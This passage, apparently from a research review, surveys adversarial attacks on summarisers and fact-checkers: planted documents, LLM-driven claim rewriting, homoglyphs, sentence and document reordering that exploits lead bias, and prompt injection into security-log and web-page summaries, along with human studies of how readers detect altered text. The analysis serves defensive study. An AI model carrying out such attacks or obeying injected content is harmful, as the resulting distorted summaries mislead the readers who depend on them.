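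The result suggests that adding a few documents in ordinary language can change what a summariser writes, even if the attacker has no access to its internals. The rates do not carry over, because a summariser that receives a fixed set of documents always reads the planted one. The attacker doesn't have to get past a search program, so the effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because most of the set will usually be genuine. When Gong and colleagues increased the number of documents the model read from seven to nine, planted documents appeared more often, but the average shift in opinion fell from 20.4% to 18.0%.

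Gong and colleagues also classify each answer only as supporting, opposing or neutral, without checking whether it represents its sources correctly. If two of five articles criticise a politician, a correct summary that mentions the criticism could raise the opinion score, and so could a faulty one that attributes the criticism to all five.

### Rewriting claims and search results

In research on rewriting, new attacks beat old ones by wider margins, but the texts are much shorter. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) attacks automated fact-checkers that look up evidence and judge whether a claim is true. The attacker has ten attempts and sees only the verdict on each claim submitted. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and another revises the rewriting instructions after each failure. Every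 rewrite must pass two similarity tests, a coherence check, and a check by GPT-4o that the main assertion is unchanged.

The researchers used 500 political statements. The baselines were four attacks that change characters or words. The last column gives the best of these for each fact-checker.

| Fact-checker | Rewriting with revised instructions | Rewriting with fixed instructions | Best character or word attack |
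|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster (an older system) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

The comparison is uneven, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. The character and word attacks need the model's probabilities, which the fact-checkers do not reveal, so they were developed using a different model. The rewriting attack was developed against its actual target. The version with fixed instructions had the same access but did not learn from its failures, and it still did far better than the baselines, so learning from failures was not essential. However, this result does not separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of access to the target. Separating them would require a word-level attack that tries its changes on the real fact-checker.

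Some rewrites may also have succeeded because they changed the claim. They used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. "The bridge might close" is a weaker claim than "The bridge will close", and may be true when the stronger one is false. A changed verdict could then be correct. Human judges helped set the similarity thresholds on a separate sample, but Bethany and colleagues report no human evaluation of the successful rewrites.

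These claims are too short to be passages in the sense of this chapter. They are typically one or two sentences long, and the originals averaged 103 characters. A rewrite counted as coherent if GPT-4o-mini found it grammatical, readable and natural. Three people who judged coherence in 200 pairs of claims agreed perfectly. This would be surprising for long documents but is less so for single sentences, which leave little room for contradiction.

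The search method should carry over better than the success rates. An attacker who wants the lorries left out of a summary can check after each attempt whether the summary mentions them. This yes-or-no answer is as much feedback as Bethany and colleagues' attacker had, and a language model could use it to revise a whole paragraph. The added hedges might carry over too, since a faithful summary of a passage full of "reportedly" should sound less certain. But the attacker would also have to check the rewritten paragraph against the rest of the document, a step that a two-sentence claim doesn't require because it has no surrounding text.

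An earlier paper on search engines, *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024), used language models to attack programs that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. The main target, monoT5, takes the query and the passage followed by the word "Relevant", and the score is the probability that the next word is "true". The attacker needs to know this format but not the query or the model's parameters. In one version of the attack, ChatGPT or Alpaca, an open model, paraphrases the passage to include words such as "relevant" or "true". In another, the model writes a one-sentence summary containing such words, and the attacker puts it before the unaltered passage.

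In an example using a two-sentence passage about fleas, rewriting the passage raised its score from 0.11 to 0.33, less than repeating "true" at the start, which raised it to 0.46. In the full experiment on repeated words, the result depended heavily on the model. For the base version of monoT5, adding a word from the format five times to the start of each passage moved passages up by an average of about 64 places on one set of queries. For the largest version, even the most effective placement of the same word moved passages down by an average of about four places.

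Little of this carries over to summarisers, because the attack exploits a scoring format, which summarisers don't have, in which a single word decides the result. The position effect is more relevant. The monoT5 models mostly raised a passage's rank when the added words came at the start and lowered it when they came at the end. Lead bias is a reason to expect that an added sentence would also affect a summariser more at the start of a source, but the two effects could have different causes.

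In its implementation section, *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that changes individual words, although its abstract describes changes "across sentences, paragraphs, and documents". The procedure uses gradients to find the words that most influence a classifier and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, repeating this until the classifier gives the wrong label. It has no step that moves, adds or rewrites a paragraph.

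The results are strong for a word-level attack. On film reviews, the accuracy of a BERT classifier fell from 90.9% to 7.4% after the attack changed 2.7% of the words. An earlier attack changed 4.4% of the words and left the accuracy at 11.4%. On short news items, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 6.7%, but the attack had to change 8.6% of the words. These results are not evidence about passages or summaries, but they do suggest that readers should check what an attack edits before accepting its description as a word-level, sentence-level or passage-level attack.

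### Direct tests on summarisers

Some studies have directly tested moving or removing content. Thota and Nilizadeh changed the position of whole documents in a set (the next section compares the results), and Paschali and colleagues deleted points from radiology reports. Few studies have directly tested adding or rewriting a coherent passage. Most recent experiments that add text to a summariser's source use prompt injection instead.

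*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested this on language models that process security logs. Summaries were much easier to distort than classifications. One type of attack imitated the formatting around the log and added a false verdict. It succeeded in 96% of cases when only basic defences were in place. The summaries left out the intrusion, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, but they almost never called the activity harmless outright. However, the attack depended on false formatting, which an ordinary paragraph in a news report would not have.

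*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) studies instructions hidden in the HTML of web pages that a model summarises. Visitors need not see any change, so the text they read can stay coherent without any effort from the attacker.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* comes closer to a coherent addition, because its simulated attacker writes a plausible article with invented evidence for a false story, then inserts commands into it. If the summary presents the story as true, the cause could be the article, the commands or both. Testing the same article without the commands would separate their effects.

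Any such test would also have to allow for how much summaries vary when the source is unchanged. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarise one unaltered news article 100 times with the same prompt and settings. The summaries' BERTScores against the human summary ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Two summaries chosen at random would usually differ by less than these extremes, but an attacker who keeps the worst of many results is also selecting an extreme.

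## Which level of change moves summaries most?

The experiments with synonyms, paraphrases and planted documents used different models, texts and measures, so their results cannot show whether changing a word affects a summary more than moving a document does. In 2024, Thota and Nilizadeh ran eleven attacks, from altering one letter to moving one document, on the same summarisers and the same texts. This is the most direct comparison of levels, but its measure and some of its figures need careful reading.

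### Aiming at the opening sentences

Journalists usually put the most important facts first, and a model trained on news articles and their summaries learns to favour the opening. This lead bias is useful as long as sources follow the convention, but an attacker can exploit it. Li's paraphrase attack runs the summariser once for every sentence to find the ones that matter. An attacker who relies on lead bias can skip this step and assume that the opening matters.

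When a summariser reads several documents, it may also give more weight to the earlier ones. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore targeted the first two or three sentences of the first document, which both tendencies should favour. They made these changes:

- **Characters:** inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or replacing a letter with a homoglyph
- **Words:** deleting a word, replacing it with a synonym, or respelling it in homoglyphs
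- **Sentences:** paraphrasing a sentence, respelling it in homoglyphs, or moving it from the top of the document to the bottom
- **Documents:** moving the first document to the end of the set

The attacks on characters and words targeted only words in the opening that tf-idf picked out as important and that also appeared in the model's original summary. An attacker would therefore have to run the summariser once before making any changes.

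The six summarisers were BART, PEGASUS, a small version of T5, and the chatbots GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet. The texts came from Multi-News, which groups news articles about the same event, and Multi-XScience, which groups abstracts of scientific papers. Thota and Nilizadeh sampled 2,000 sets of two or three documents from each collection and kept each set to about 1,024 tokens. Each document is therefore only a few hundred words long, and moving the first document to the end of a two-document set just swaps the two.

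### Lead inclusion before and after the attacks

The main measure asks of each set whether the targeted sentences appear in the summary:

lead inclusion = sets whose summary contains the targeted sentences ÷ all sets

BART's lead inclusion on unaltered Multi-News articles was 87.4%, which would be 1,748 of 2,000 sets. An attacker tries to lower this rate. The table gives the Multi-News rates for two attacks that reword the opening and two that move it.

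| Summariser | Before | Synonym | Paraphrase | Sentence moved | Document moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87.4% | 36.24% | 13.77% | 20.2% | 10.92% |
| T5 | 82.6% | 43.55% | 26.55% | 15.41% | 9.24% |
| PEGASUS | 82.7% | 38.61% | 24.53% | 12.1% | 14.56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 87.34% | 83.5% | 28.71% | 21.73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 91.45% | 90.23% | 87.9% | 34.62% | 19.02% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.93% | 89.25% | 75.83% | 16.4% | 11.93% |

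All four attacks worked on the encoder-decoder models. On the chatbots, synonyms lowered lead inclusion by less than 6 points and paraphrases by 4 to 19, whereas moving the sentence lowered it by at least 57 points and moving the document by at least 71. Results on the scientific abstracts were similar. The chatbots still included the opening in 71% to 81% of summaries after paraphrasing, but in only 15% to 31% after document reordering. Chance variation between runs cannot explain falls this large, because it would also have lowered the rates before the attacks.

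The chatbots' resistance to synonyms is more impressive than it first appears, because some of the synonyms were poor. In the printed example, a woman is brought into court "for a listening" instead of a hearing. But this resistance is narrow, because a model can keep reporting the opening sentence while changing what it says about everything else. Askari and colleagues tested paraphrases because they thought that replacing single words changes sentence structure too little to challenge a summariser, and the general language models in their experiment did lose some ROUGE when key sentences were reworded.

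### Is it the level that matters?

For the chatbots, the position of the opening made far more difference than the size of the changed unit. GPT-3.5 included the opening 83.5% of the time after a paraphrase and 28.71% of the time after the sentence moved, though both attacks change a single sentence. Moving the document produced the lowest rate for five of the six summarisers, but the sentence-level results don't fit a pattern of attacks getting stronger from words up to documents.

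Homoglyphs allow a cleaner comparison, because Thota and Nilizadeh applied the same kind of change at three levels. These are the rates on Multi-News:

| Summariser | Before | One character | One word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87.4% | 14.4% | 16.33% | 11.63% |
| T5 | 82.6% | 18.77% | 17.73% | 18.1% |
| PEGASUS | 82.7% | 19.55% | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 80.9% | 36.6% | 37.32% |
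| Claude Sonnet | 91.45% | 87.2% | 64.71% | 67.49% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.93% | 82.89% | 32.9% | 28.76% |

For the encoder-decoder models, attacking one character did nearly as much damage as attacking a whole sentence. For the chatbots, attacking a word did much more damage than attacking a character, but attacking a whole sentence added almost nothing. A chatbot can probably recognise a word with one strange letter but not one made up mostly of strange letters, and once it has lost an important word, losing the rest of the sentence may not matter much. On the scientific abstracts, though, the sentence attack did more harm than the word attack. GPT-3.5's rate was 57.92% after the word attack and 41.26% after the sentence attack.

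None of these comparisons holds the size of the change constant, whether measured by words replaced or text moved. They cover only the particular attacks that Thota and Nilizadeh chose, and other attacks at each level could have produced a different ranking.

### Is the summary worse without the opening?

Moving a document preserves the meaning of the source, so the attack reveals a fault only if the meaning of the summary changes. Lead inclusion does not measure whether it does.

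Suppose a set contains the report on Marl Bridge and a local radio station's article that begins "Cracked beams have closed Marl Bridge until March". If the report is moved to the end of the set, the summariser might take the same facts from the radio station's opening. This would count as a successful attack under lead inclusion, although readers would lose no information. Multi-News probably contains many such substitutes, since every set consists of articles about one event.

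Thota and Nilizadeh also don't report how often summaries included the opening of a document that was in last place from the start. If GPT-3.5 did so about 22% of the time, its rate of 21.73% after the attack would be normal for that position. This would still be evidence of a bias towards the first document, but the result of the attack would look less like a breakdown.

Sometimes the sentence missing from the summary contains the story's main point. In a report from the World Cup in Russia, the city of Samara had asked residents to shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans. After Thota and Nilizadeh replaced letters in "save" with homoglyphs, the new summary gave only the water company's remarks about demand and supply. Everything in it was true, but it left out the request to residents. They acknowledge that such summaries are still meaningful but lack key information.

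They suggest, based on the reordering results, that these systems may put document structure above the importance of the content. This may be reasonable for sentences within an article, because a journalist chose what to put at the top. A sentence's position is therefore evidence of its importance, and human readers use it too. The order of documents in a set is often arbitrary, in which case a summariser has no good reason to prefer the first. But if a search program has sorted the documents by relevance, their order carries some information.

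The attack that best exposes a fault is also the hardest to carry out, because an attacker rarely controls the order of the whole set. Moving a sentence within one's own article is easy and was nearly as effective, but it can leave pronouns with nothing to refer to. It also fits Thota and Nilizadeh's fact-checking scenario poorly, because putting a fabricated claim at the bottom of an article hides it from many of the readers it is meant to deceive as well as from the summariser.

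### A different ranking by ROUGE

The same experiments give another order when ROUGE is the measure. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on Multi-News, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Summariser | Before | Synonym | Paraphrase | Homoglyph word | Sentence moved | Document moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.325 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.190 |
| T5 | 0.410 | 0.352 | 0.290 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.120 |
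| PEGASUS | 0.370 | 0.310 | 0.230 | 0.130 | 0.198 | 0.170 |

Respelling a word in homoglyphs hurt BART and PEGASUS more than moving a document did. Of the eleven attacks, moving a document was the most damaging for T5, the third most damaging for PEGASUS and the seventh for BART. On the scientific abstracts, the homoglyph respelling hurt all three models slightly more than moving a document did.

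Paraphrase was the third most effective attack on BART by lead inclusion, but the second least effective by ROUGE. This may be because BART's summaries still contained much of the opening's content, but the check for lead inclusion did not detect it. BART may instead have drawn on other sentences that also overlapped with the reference summary.

Thota and Nilizadeh describe ROUGE as a comparison with the "original summary". This is presumably the human-written summary, since the model's own earlier summary would score 1 against itself before any attack. They give no ROUGE scores for the chatbots, so there is no evidence on whether the chatbots' summaries got worse when reordering caused large falls in lead inclusion.

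### How reliable are the figures?

An abstractive summary rarely repeats a sentence word for word, so measuring whether a sentence is present requires a rule for what counts. Thota and Nilizadeh give no such rule or threshold. They treat the original Samara summary as containing the article's opening sentence, although it leaves out the remark about Russian hospitality, so they cannot be requiring an exact copy. Robustsumm's *Framework of Adversarial Perturbations*, a page from the same project, mentions using cosine similarity to compare summaries with parts of the documents, but only so that the attacker can confirm lead bias beforehand.

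The missing rule matters most for paraphrases. Suppose the attacker rewords "The council closed Marl Bridge to all traffic on Monday" as "No vehicle has crossed Marl Bridge since Monday, on the council's orders", and the summary says "The bridge has been shut since Monday". Checking the summary against the original wording could give a different answer from checking it against the paraphrase. The chatbots' high rates after paraphrasing suggest that the check tolerated a good deal of rewording, but it could still have missed some sentences that the summary expressed in other words.

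This would be hard to get right even with a published rule. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a detector of omitted facts that measures how much a summary depends on a particular fact in the source. The test used 80 matched pairs from a collection of meeting summaries, with a fact covered in one half of each pair and omitted in the other. After the researchers adjusted for paraphrases that preserve meaning, the detector's AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

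The 2024 paper's results table and text also disagree about BART's lead inclusion on Multi-News. The table gives 13.77% after paraphrasing, 11.63% after whole-sentence homoglyphs and 20.2% after sentence reordering, while the text gives 20.2% for paraphrasing, 13.77% for homoglyphs and 11.63% for reordering. Moving a sentence did more harm than paraphrasing it for every other model on Multi-News, and for BART too if the text is correct. BART's results on the scientific abstracts favour the table, because paraphrasing has the lower rate there too (14.97% against 17.76% for reordering). The appendix also describes testing the chatbots only on Multi-News, but the table lists chatbot results for both collections.

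A further discrepancy appears in Robustsumm's *Attacks Against Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, which documents a tool for running the attacks. The tool's "sentence reorder" rearranges the words in a sentence, and its "document reorder" rearranges the sentences in a document. If the experiments used these definitions, the last column of the tables above would describe scrambled documents instead of relocated ones. The tool's list of attacks also differs from the paper's, for example by including repeated characters, so it may not be the code behind the published results.

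Thota and Nilizadeh also report ROUGE scores for only the summaries that kept the targeted sentences, and these scores follow a strange pattern. In all 66 combinations of model, collection and attack, the score is lower than the corresponding overall score by exactly 0.03 for attacks on characters and words, and by exactly 0.12 for attacks on sentences and documents. Separate measurements on a different selection of summaries would not produce constant gaps. Subtracting 0.12 also gives T5 an average ROUGE-1 score of 0 after document reordering, which would mean that no summary shared even a word like "the" with its reference. Thota and Nilizadeh do not explain the pattern. The pattern does not show that the lead-inclusion rates are wrong, but small differences between them are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

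### Position effects in newer models

Newer models have long since replaced all three chatbots. The same researchers' 2026 tests included newer models but averaged results across the different kinds of change, so they don't show whether reordering still has such a large effect. The remaining evidence comes from studies that look for position effects in summaries with no attacker involved.

Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, proposed "position bias" as a broader term than lead bias, covering a model's tendency to favour any part of its input unfairly. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) later described their results as showing a fairly mild lead bias in GPT-3.5 and much greater sensitivity to early content in some other models, especially in very short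 summaries. GPT-3.5's lead bias can be mild despite its 64-point fall after sentence reordering, because a model's summaries can nearly always mention the opening and still take most of their content from elsewhere.

Alessa and colleagues found only a slight bias towards the beginning of the source. They divided each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each. For GPT-3.5 on Amazon reviews, the average similarity was 0.848 to the first third, 0.826 to the middle and 0.825 to the end. Across four models and two collections, similarity to the first third exceeded similarity to the middle by more than 0.05 in 4.0% to 7.6% of cases. They don't report how often the middle scored higher by the same margin. The bias may also arise because people put more of their main points at the beginning. To separate position from content, an experimenter has to put the same text in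 different places.

Ma tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 120 news articles about abortion, arranged in 40 groups of three: one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, all of similar length. Ma prompted the model to summarise each group, in all six possible orders, as a neutral overview that represented every side fairly, then compared each summary with each of its three source articles.

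Summaries were closer in meaning, as measured by BERTScore, to whichever article came first. Articles in first place scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher than articles of the same stance in second or third place, while second and third place did not differ significantly. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in BERTScore for the supportive and neutral articles, and about 4% for the opposed ones. It had no significant effect on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of shared words, or on SummaC, which measures factual consistency. It is hard to translate a BERTScore difference of 0.03 into facts gained or lost, and the study covers one model and one topic. But the effect appeared even though the model was prompted to treat all sides fairly.

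Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 181 news events, each covered by about four articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each model summarised the articles in a random order and with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first. ROUGE-1 typically differed by less than 0.02 between orders, and none of 195 statistical tests on five fairness measures showed a significant difference.

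These measures could easily miss a preference for the first article. Huang and colleagues had no human summaries, so they compared each summary with its source documents and reported one score per model and order. If a summary takes more from the first article and less from the third, its overlap with the first rises and its overlap with the third falls, so the average may barely change. One of the fairness measures is the gap between the most and least represented political leanings. A summary that changes from mostly left-leaning to mostly right-leaning could have the same gap before and after. The results are therefore evidence that order doesn't make summaries less balanced overall, but weaker evidence that every article gets equal weight.

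The reported p-values are also puzzling. They all lie between 0.497 and 0.695, but if order had no effect, 195 separate tests should have produced values spread between 0 and 1. The range may describe averages over groups of tests, which could conceal an effect in a single model.

Tests of question answering suggest that newer models can find information anywhere in a document. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in several languages, GPT-5 answered 80.4% of questions correctly when the relevant paragraph was near the beginning, 78.9% when it was in the middle and 80.2% when it was near the end. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest when the paragraph was in the middle (77.4%) and lowest when it was near the end (71.8%). But a summariser has to select what is important without a question to guide it, so it may still leave out a fact because of where it appears, even if it could find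 that fact when asked.

The effect of position may not be stable even within one model. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports tests in which Gemma 4 answered questions using two sources that disagreed. When framing and order competed directly, the framing of the sources shifted the model's answer about four times as much as their order did (1.054 against 0.265 nats, a logarithmic unit of probability). The effect of order also varied by a factor of at least five, depending on how the headers were worded and how much text the sources shared. If the same holds for summaries, an attacker who gets a document into first place cannot know how much that will help without testing the particular system.

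The causes of position bias give some reason to expect it to persist. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces it partly to training tasks that require a model to recall information from much earlier in a text, and partly to model design. Chatbots are usually autoregressive. They process text from left to right, which encourages a preference for the beginning. Encoder-decoder models, whose encoders process text in both directions, showed weaker position effects in those experiments. But lead inclusion fell almost as much for BART and PEGASUS as for the chatbots when the first document moved, so their preference for the opening probably comes mostly from training on news. The same study found that more complex models have weaker position effects.

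The 2024 pattern therefore holds only in part. Order still affected the summaries of at least one 2025 model, but the measured effect was modest, and no available study shows a current chatbot dropping the opening from most of its summaries after a document is moved. There is even less recent evidence for the other half of the pattern, that rewording has little effect on chatbots' summaries, because none of these newer studies compares rewording with reordering in summaries. The only one that compares framing with order tested question answering, and framing had the larger effect.

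## Are larger changes easier to detect?

Changing more of a document may do more damage to its summary, but it also gives readers more to notice. Li says that attacks on summarisers have to change enough to fool the model but not so much that people detect them. To test this claim, someone would have to make changes of several sizes and measure both the damage and the detection rate at each size, but Li's thesis measures only the damage.

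### The damage curve

Li varied the share of sentences that the paraphrase attack rewords, from 5% to 30%, and plotted the effect on PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 score for five collections. The damage grew until the attack reworded about 20% of the sentences and then levelled off. Li therefore used 20% in the main experiments.

The levelling off could mean that the attack had run out of important sentences, since it rewords the most influential ones first. It could also come from the attack's limit of five sentences. If documents average 25 sentences, 20% is already five, so the attack would still reword only five at 30%. In a collection of longer documents, the curve would flatten earlier. Li does not say whether the limit applied in this test. If it did, the flat part of the curve only shows that rewording the same five sentences does the same damage.

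Li cites the paraphrases' similarity score of 72.8 out of 100 as evidence that the changes are subtle. Li also describes the altered documents as undetectable to human evaluators, but reports no test in which anyone tried to detect them.

If low similarity indicates a large change, Li's results contradict the trade-off. In four of the five collections, the five attacks on PEGASUS rank in the same order by damage and by similarity, so the closer an attack stayed to the original, the more damage it did. On CNN/DailyMail, the paraphrase attack had the highest similarity (69.3) and did the most damage, while adding a distracting sentence had the lowest similarity (65.5) and did the least. These results don't support the trade-off, but they are only weak evidence against it, because they compare different methods rather than different amounts of one method, and the thesis's figures have other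 problems.

### Do small changes fail to deceive?

The other half of the claim is doubtful for older summarisers. In Thota and Nilizadeh's experiments, a single homoglyph kept the opening sentences out of most of BART's summaries.

Newer models resist some small edits much better, at least in classification. *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which asks a language model to alter a text slightly, for example by misspelling up to two words or paraphrasing a sentence. It fooled GPT-3.5 about 75% of the time on a sentiment task. When Sultana and colleagues used it on classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news built from GPT-4o and Llama 3, it succeeded in at most 1.15% of cases. Their own method, which rewrites the text over several rounds with advice on why the last attempt failed, fooled GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases. However,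 this method had both more freedom to rewrite and feedback from the target, so the results do not show that larger edits caused its higher success rate.

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of edit sizes on a task closer to summarisation, editing scientific papers to make language models review them more favourably. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, the success rate hardly depended on the size of the edit. Misspellings succeeded for 90% of papers, synonyms for 92%, and rewriting sentences in a biblical style also for 92%.

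The researchers set a low bar for success, though. The model gave each paper eight scores of up to 10, and an attack succeeded if the total rose by even one point. For these three methods, the attack queried the model between 32 and 52 times per paper and kept the best version it found. The model's output was partly random, and the study included no random edits for comparison. Some successes may therefore be due to chance, which would make the success rates for large and small changes look more alike than they are.

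### Different measures of size

Which change is larger depends on the measure. The table compares five changes to an imaginary article of 25 sentences, each 20 words long. Similarity is the average score from comparing each original sentence with its new version, where 1 means identical.

| Change | Words edited | Sentences edited or added | Average similarity | Furthest distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
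| A homoglyph in one word | 1 | 1 | at least 0.96 | none |
| "March" becomes "May" | 1 | 1 | close to 1 | none |
| Five sentences paraphrased | perhaps 60 | 5 | 0.95 | none |
| Opening sentence moved to the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 places |
| New five-sentence paragraph at the end | 100 | 5 | 1 | none |

Moving the opening is the smallest change by words edited but the largest by distance. Adding the new paragraph is the largest change by words edited, but it does not affect average similarity because its sentences have no originals to be compared with. No measure in the table distinguishes a harmless one-word edit from one that changes the reopening date of a bridge.

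Some researchers use two measures together. Xu and colleagues accept an altered text x′ only if

share of words changed ≤ τ₁ and BERTScore(x, x′) ≥ τ₂

where τ₁ and τ₂ are limits chosen in advance. This rules out both a text with many new words and a text whose few new words change the meaning a lot, provided that BERTScore registers the change in meaning. The filter has no separate limit on how far a passage moves.

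BERTScore often fails to register changes in meaning. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an attack called BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses a technical claim. The average BERTScore for this attack was 0.983. Inserting a punctuation mark into a word changes no claim, but this attack averaged slightly lower, at 0.975. It changed the fewest characters of their five attacks but had the second-lowest average BERTScore.

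Similarity scores from different studies are not comparable either. Li's 72.8 is not a BERTScore, and even Lin and colleagues' drastic rewrite in biblical style averaged 0.856 on BERTScore.

### From similarity to the chance of being noticed

A high average similarity says little about whether readers will notice an attack. Suppose the attacker paraphrases five sentences of the 25-sentence article, and each paraphrase has Li's average similarity of 0.728. The other 20 sentences are unchanged and score 1:

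average similarity = (20 × 1 + 5 × 0.728) ÷ 25 ≈ 0.95

Suppose a reader has a 10% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, of noticing something odd in each paraphrase, independently of the others.

chance of noticing at least one = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

So an article that is 95% similar to the original could still make two readers in five suspicious. The average also doesn't show how the changes are distributed. If the attacker instead replaced one sentence with nonsense that scored 0, the average would be 0.96, higher than with the five paraphrases, but almost every reader would notice.

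Independence is a convenient assumption, but probably a false one, for several reasons:

- **Readers differ.** Suppose that half of them never notice anything and the other half notice each paraphrase with a chance of 20%. The average chance per paraphrase is still 10%, but the chance that a random reader notices at least one falls to 34%.
- **Suspicion spreads.** A reader who stops at one strange sentence will probably read the next ones more carefully.
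- **The paraphrases share a style.** If one program wrote all five, a reader who accepts the first may accept the rest for the same reason.
- **Some faults involve two sentences.** A reader notices a contradiction only by remembering both halves of it.

A shared style matters most for large changes. If each paraphrased sentence were detected independently, paraphrasing all 25 would raise the chance of detection to 93%. But a fully paraphrased article has no original sentences left for the new ones to clash with, so it might look more natural than one with only five paraphrased sentences.

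The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If the same reader wrongly suspects one ordinary sentence in a hundred, the chance that they suspect the altered article rises to 52%, but they also have a 22% chance of suspecting an unaltered one.

### Checkers with and without the original

A checker who has the original document can use a simple program to compare it with the altered version. The program finds a single changed character as reliably as a rewritten chapter, so the size of a change doesn't affect whether the checker discovers it, but may affect how they respond. News sites often correct a word or a date, so an editor might ignore a small difference but ask about a new paragraph.

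Most readers have only the altered text and can't compare it with the original, so they can notice a change only if something seems odd, such as a strange word, a break in style or a contradiction. Swapping a Latin letter for a Cyrillic lookalike (a homoglyph) is a tiny change that most readers will miss, but a program can find it by looking for words that mix the two alphabets, with very few false alarms in ordinary English text. Adding a paragraph is a much larger change, but if the paragraph is fluent and consistent with the rest of the text, both readers and programs may find nothing odd in it.

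When a checker doesn't have the original document, the size of a change affects detection only indirectly, because each extra edit is another chance to introduce something odd. This suggests a narrower version of Li's claim, that more edits should be easier to detect if the attacker uses one method and the quality of the edits stays the same. The narrower claim does not imply that a passage-level attack is easier to detect than a word-level one.

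### What readers notice in short texts

The largest of these human studies supports the narrower claim. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Nine word-level attacks had altered some of the reviews, replacing up to 40% of the words. Each participant first judged a mix of five altered and five unaltered reviews, all based on different originals, so nobody could compare two versions of the same review.

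Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews, but also 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Suspicion of altered reviews increased with the share of words changed. When participants knew how many words the attack had changed, they found 52.4% of them. The proportion they found did not depend on the share of words changed, so they found more altered words in total in heavily altered texts. This fits the idea that each edit gives readers another chance to notice the attack.

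Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated as not clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated as very clear, which was close to the rate for unaltered reviews. They were less suspicious of altered reviews when they saw grammar errors, suspecting 44.6% of those in which they saw an error and 73.0% of those in which they saw none, perhaps because they associated mistakes with human writers. An attacker who corrects every error in a casual review might therefore make it look more suspicious.

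Larger changes also made the reviews less clear, so Dyrmishi and colleagues' results do not separate the effect of size from that of oddness. Wang and colleagues came closer to separating them by applying the same limits to three word-level attacks, including a maximum of 40% of words changed. Evaluators suspected 56.5% of the texts from TextFooler, 39.1% of those from BAE, which takes its substitutes from the language model BERT, and 13.0% of those from Wang and colleagues' own attack. Attacks with the same size limit can therefore differ by a factor of four in how often evaluators suspect their texts. But the study had only two evaluators, and attacks with the same maximum may still change different numbers of words.

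Both experiments primed their participants by asking whether a computer had altered the text. People reading the news without this warning would probably notice less. Readers are also unlikely to lose attention within 50 words, so detection rates may be higher or lower for long documents.

### A test on full papers

Lin and colleagues gave 31 master's and doctoral students two detection tests on full scientific papers. In one test, participants saw an altered paper beside a clean one and had to say which was altered. In the other, they saw only an altered paper, were told what kind of attack it contained, and had to find the altered paragraph. In both tests, they could answer that they could not tell.

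The "characters changed" column covers only sentences that the attack edited. It can exceed 100% because it counts both removed and added characters.

| Attack | Characters changed | Picked the altered paper | Could not tell | Found the paragraph | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation inside words | 0.7% | 88% | 41% | 69% | 10% |
| Misspellings | 0.9% | 62% | 55% | 96% | 14% |
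| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 7.6% | 63% | 45% | 26% | 7% |
| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 13.6% | 50% | 72% | 8% | 10% |
| Biblical style | 131% | 73% | 24% | 21% | 34% |

These results seem to contradict the claim that larger changes are easier to detect. Participants detected the punctuation attack most reliably, although it changed the least text. The style attack, which changed more than a hundred times as much, came second. When participants had only the altered paper, the two smallest changes were by far the easiest to find.

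However, the success rates evidently exclude everyone who could not tell. For BERT-Attack, 72% could not tell, so the 50% success rate must mean half of the remaining 28%. If we count everyone, about 55% correctly picked the paper in biblical style and 52% the one with stray punctuation, so the largest change was detected most often, but only by a small margin. The rates for BERT-Attack and misspellings fall to 14% and 28%.

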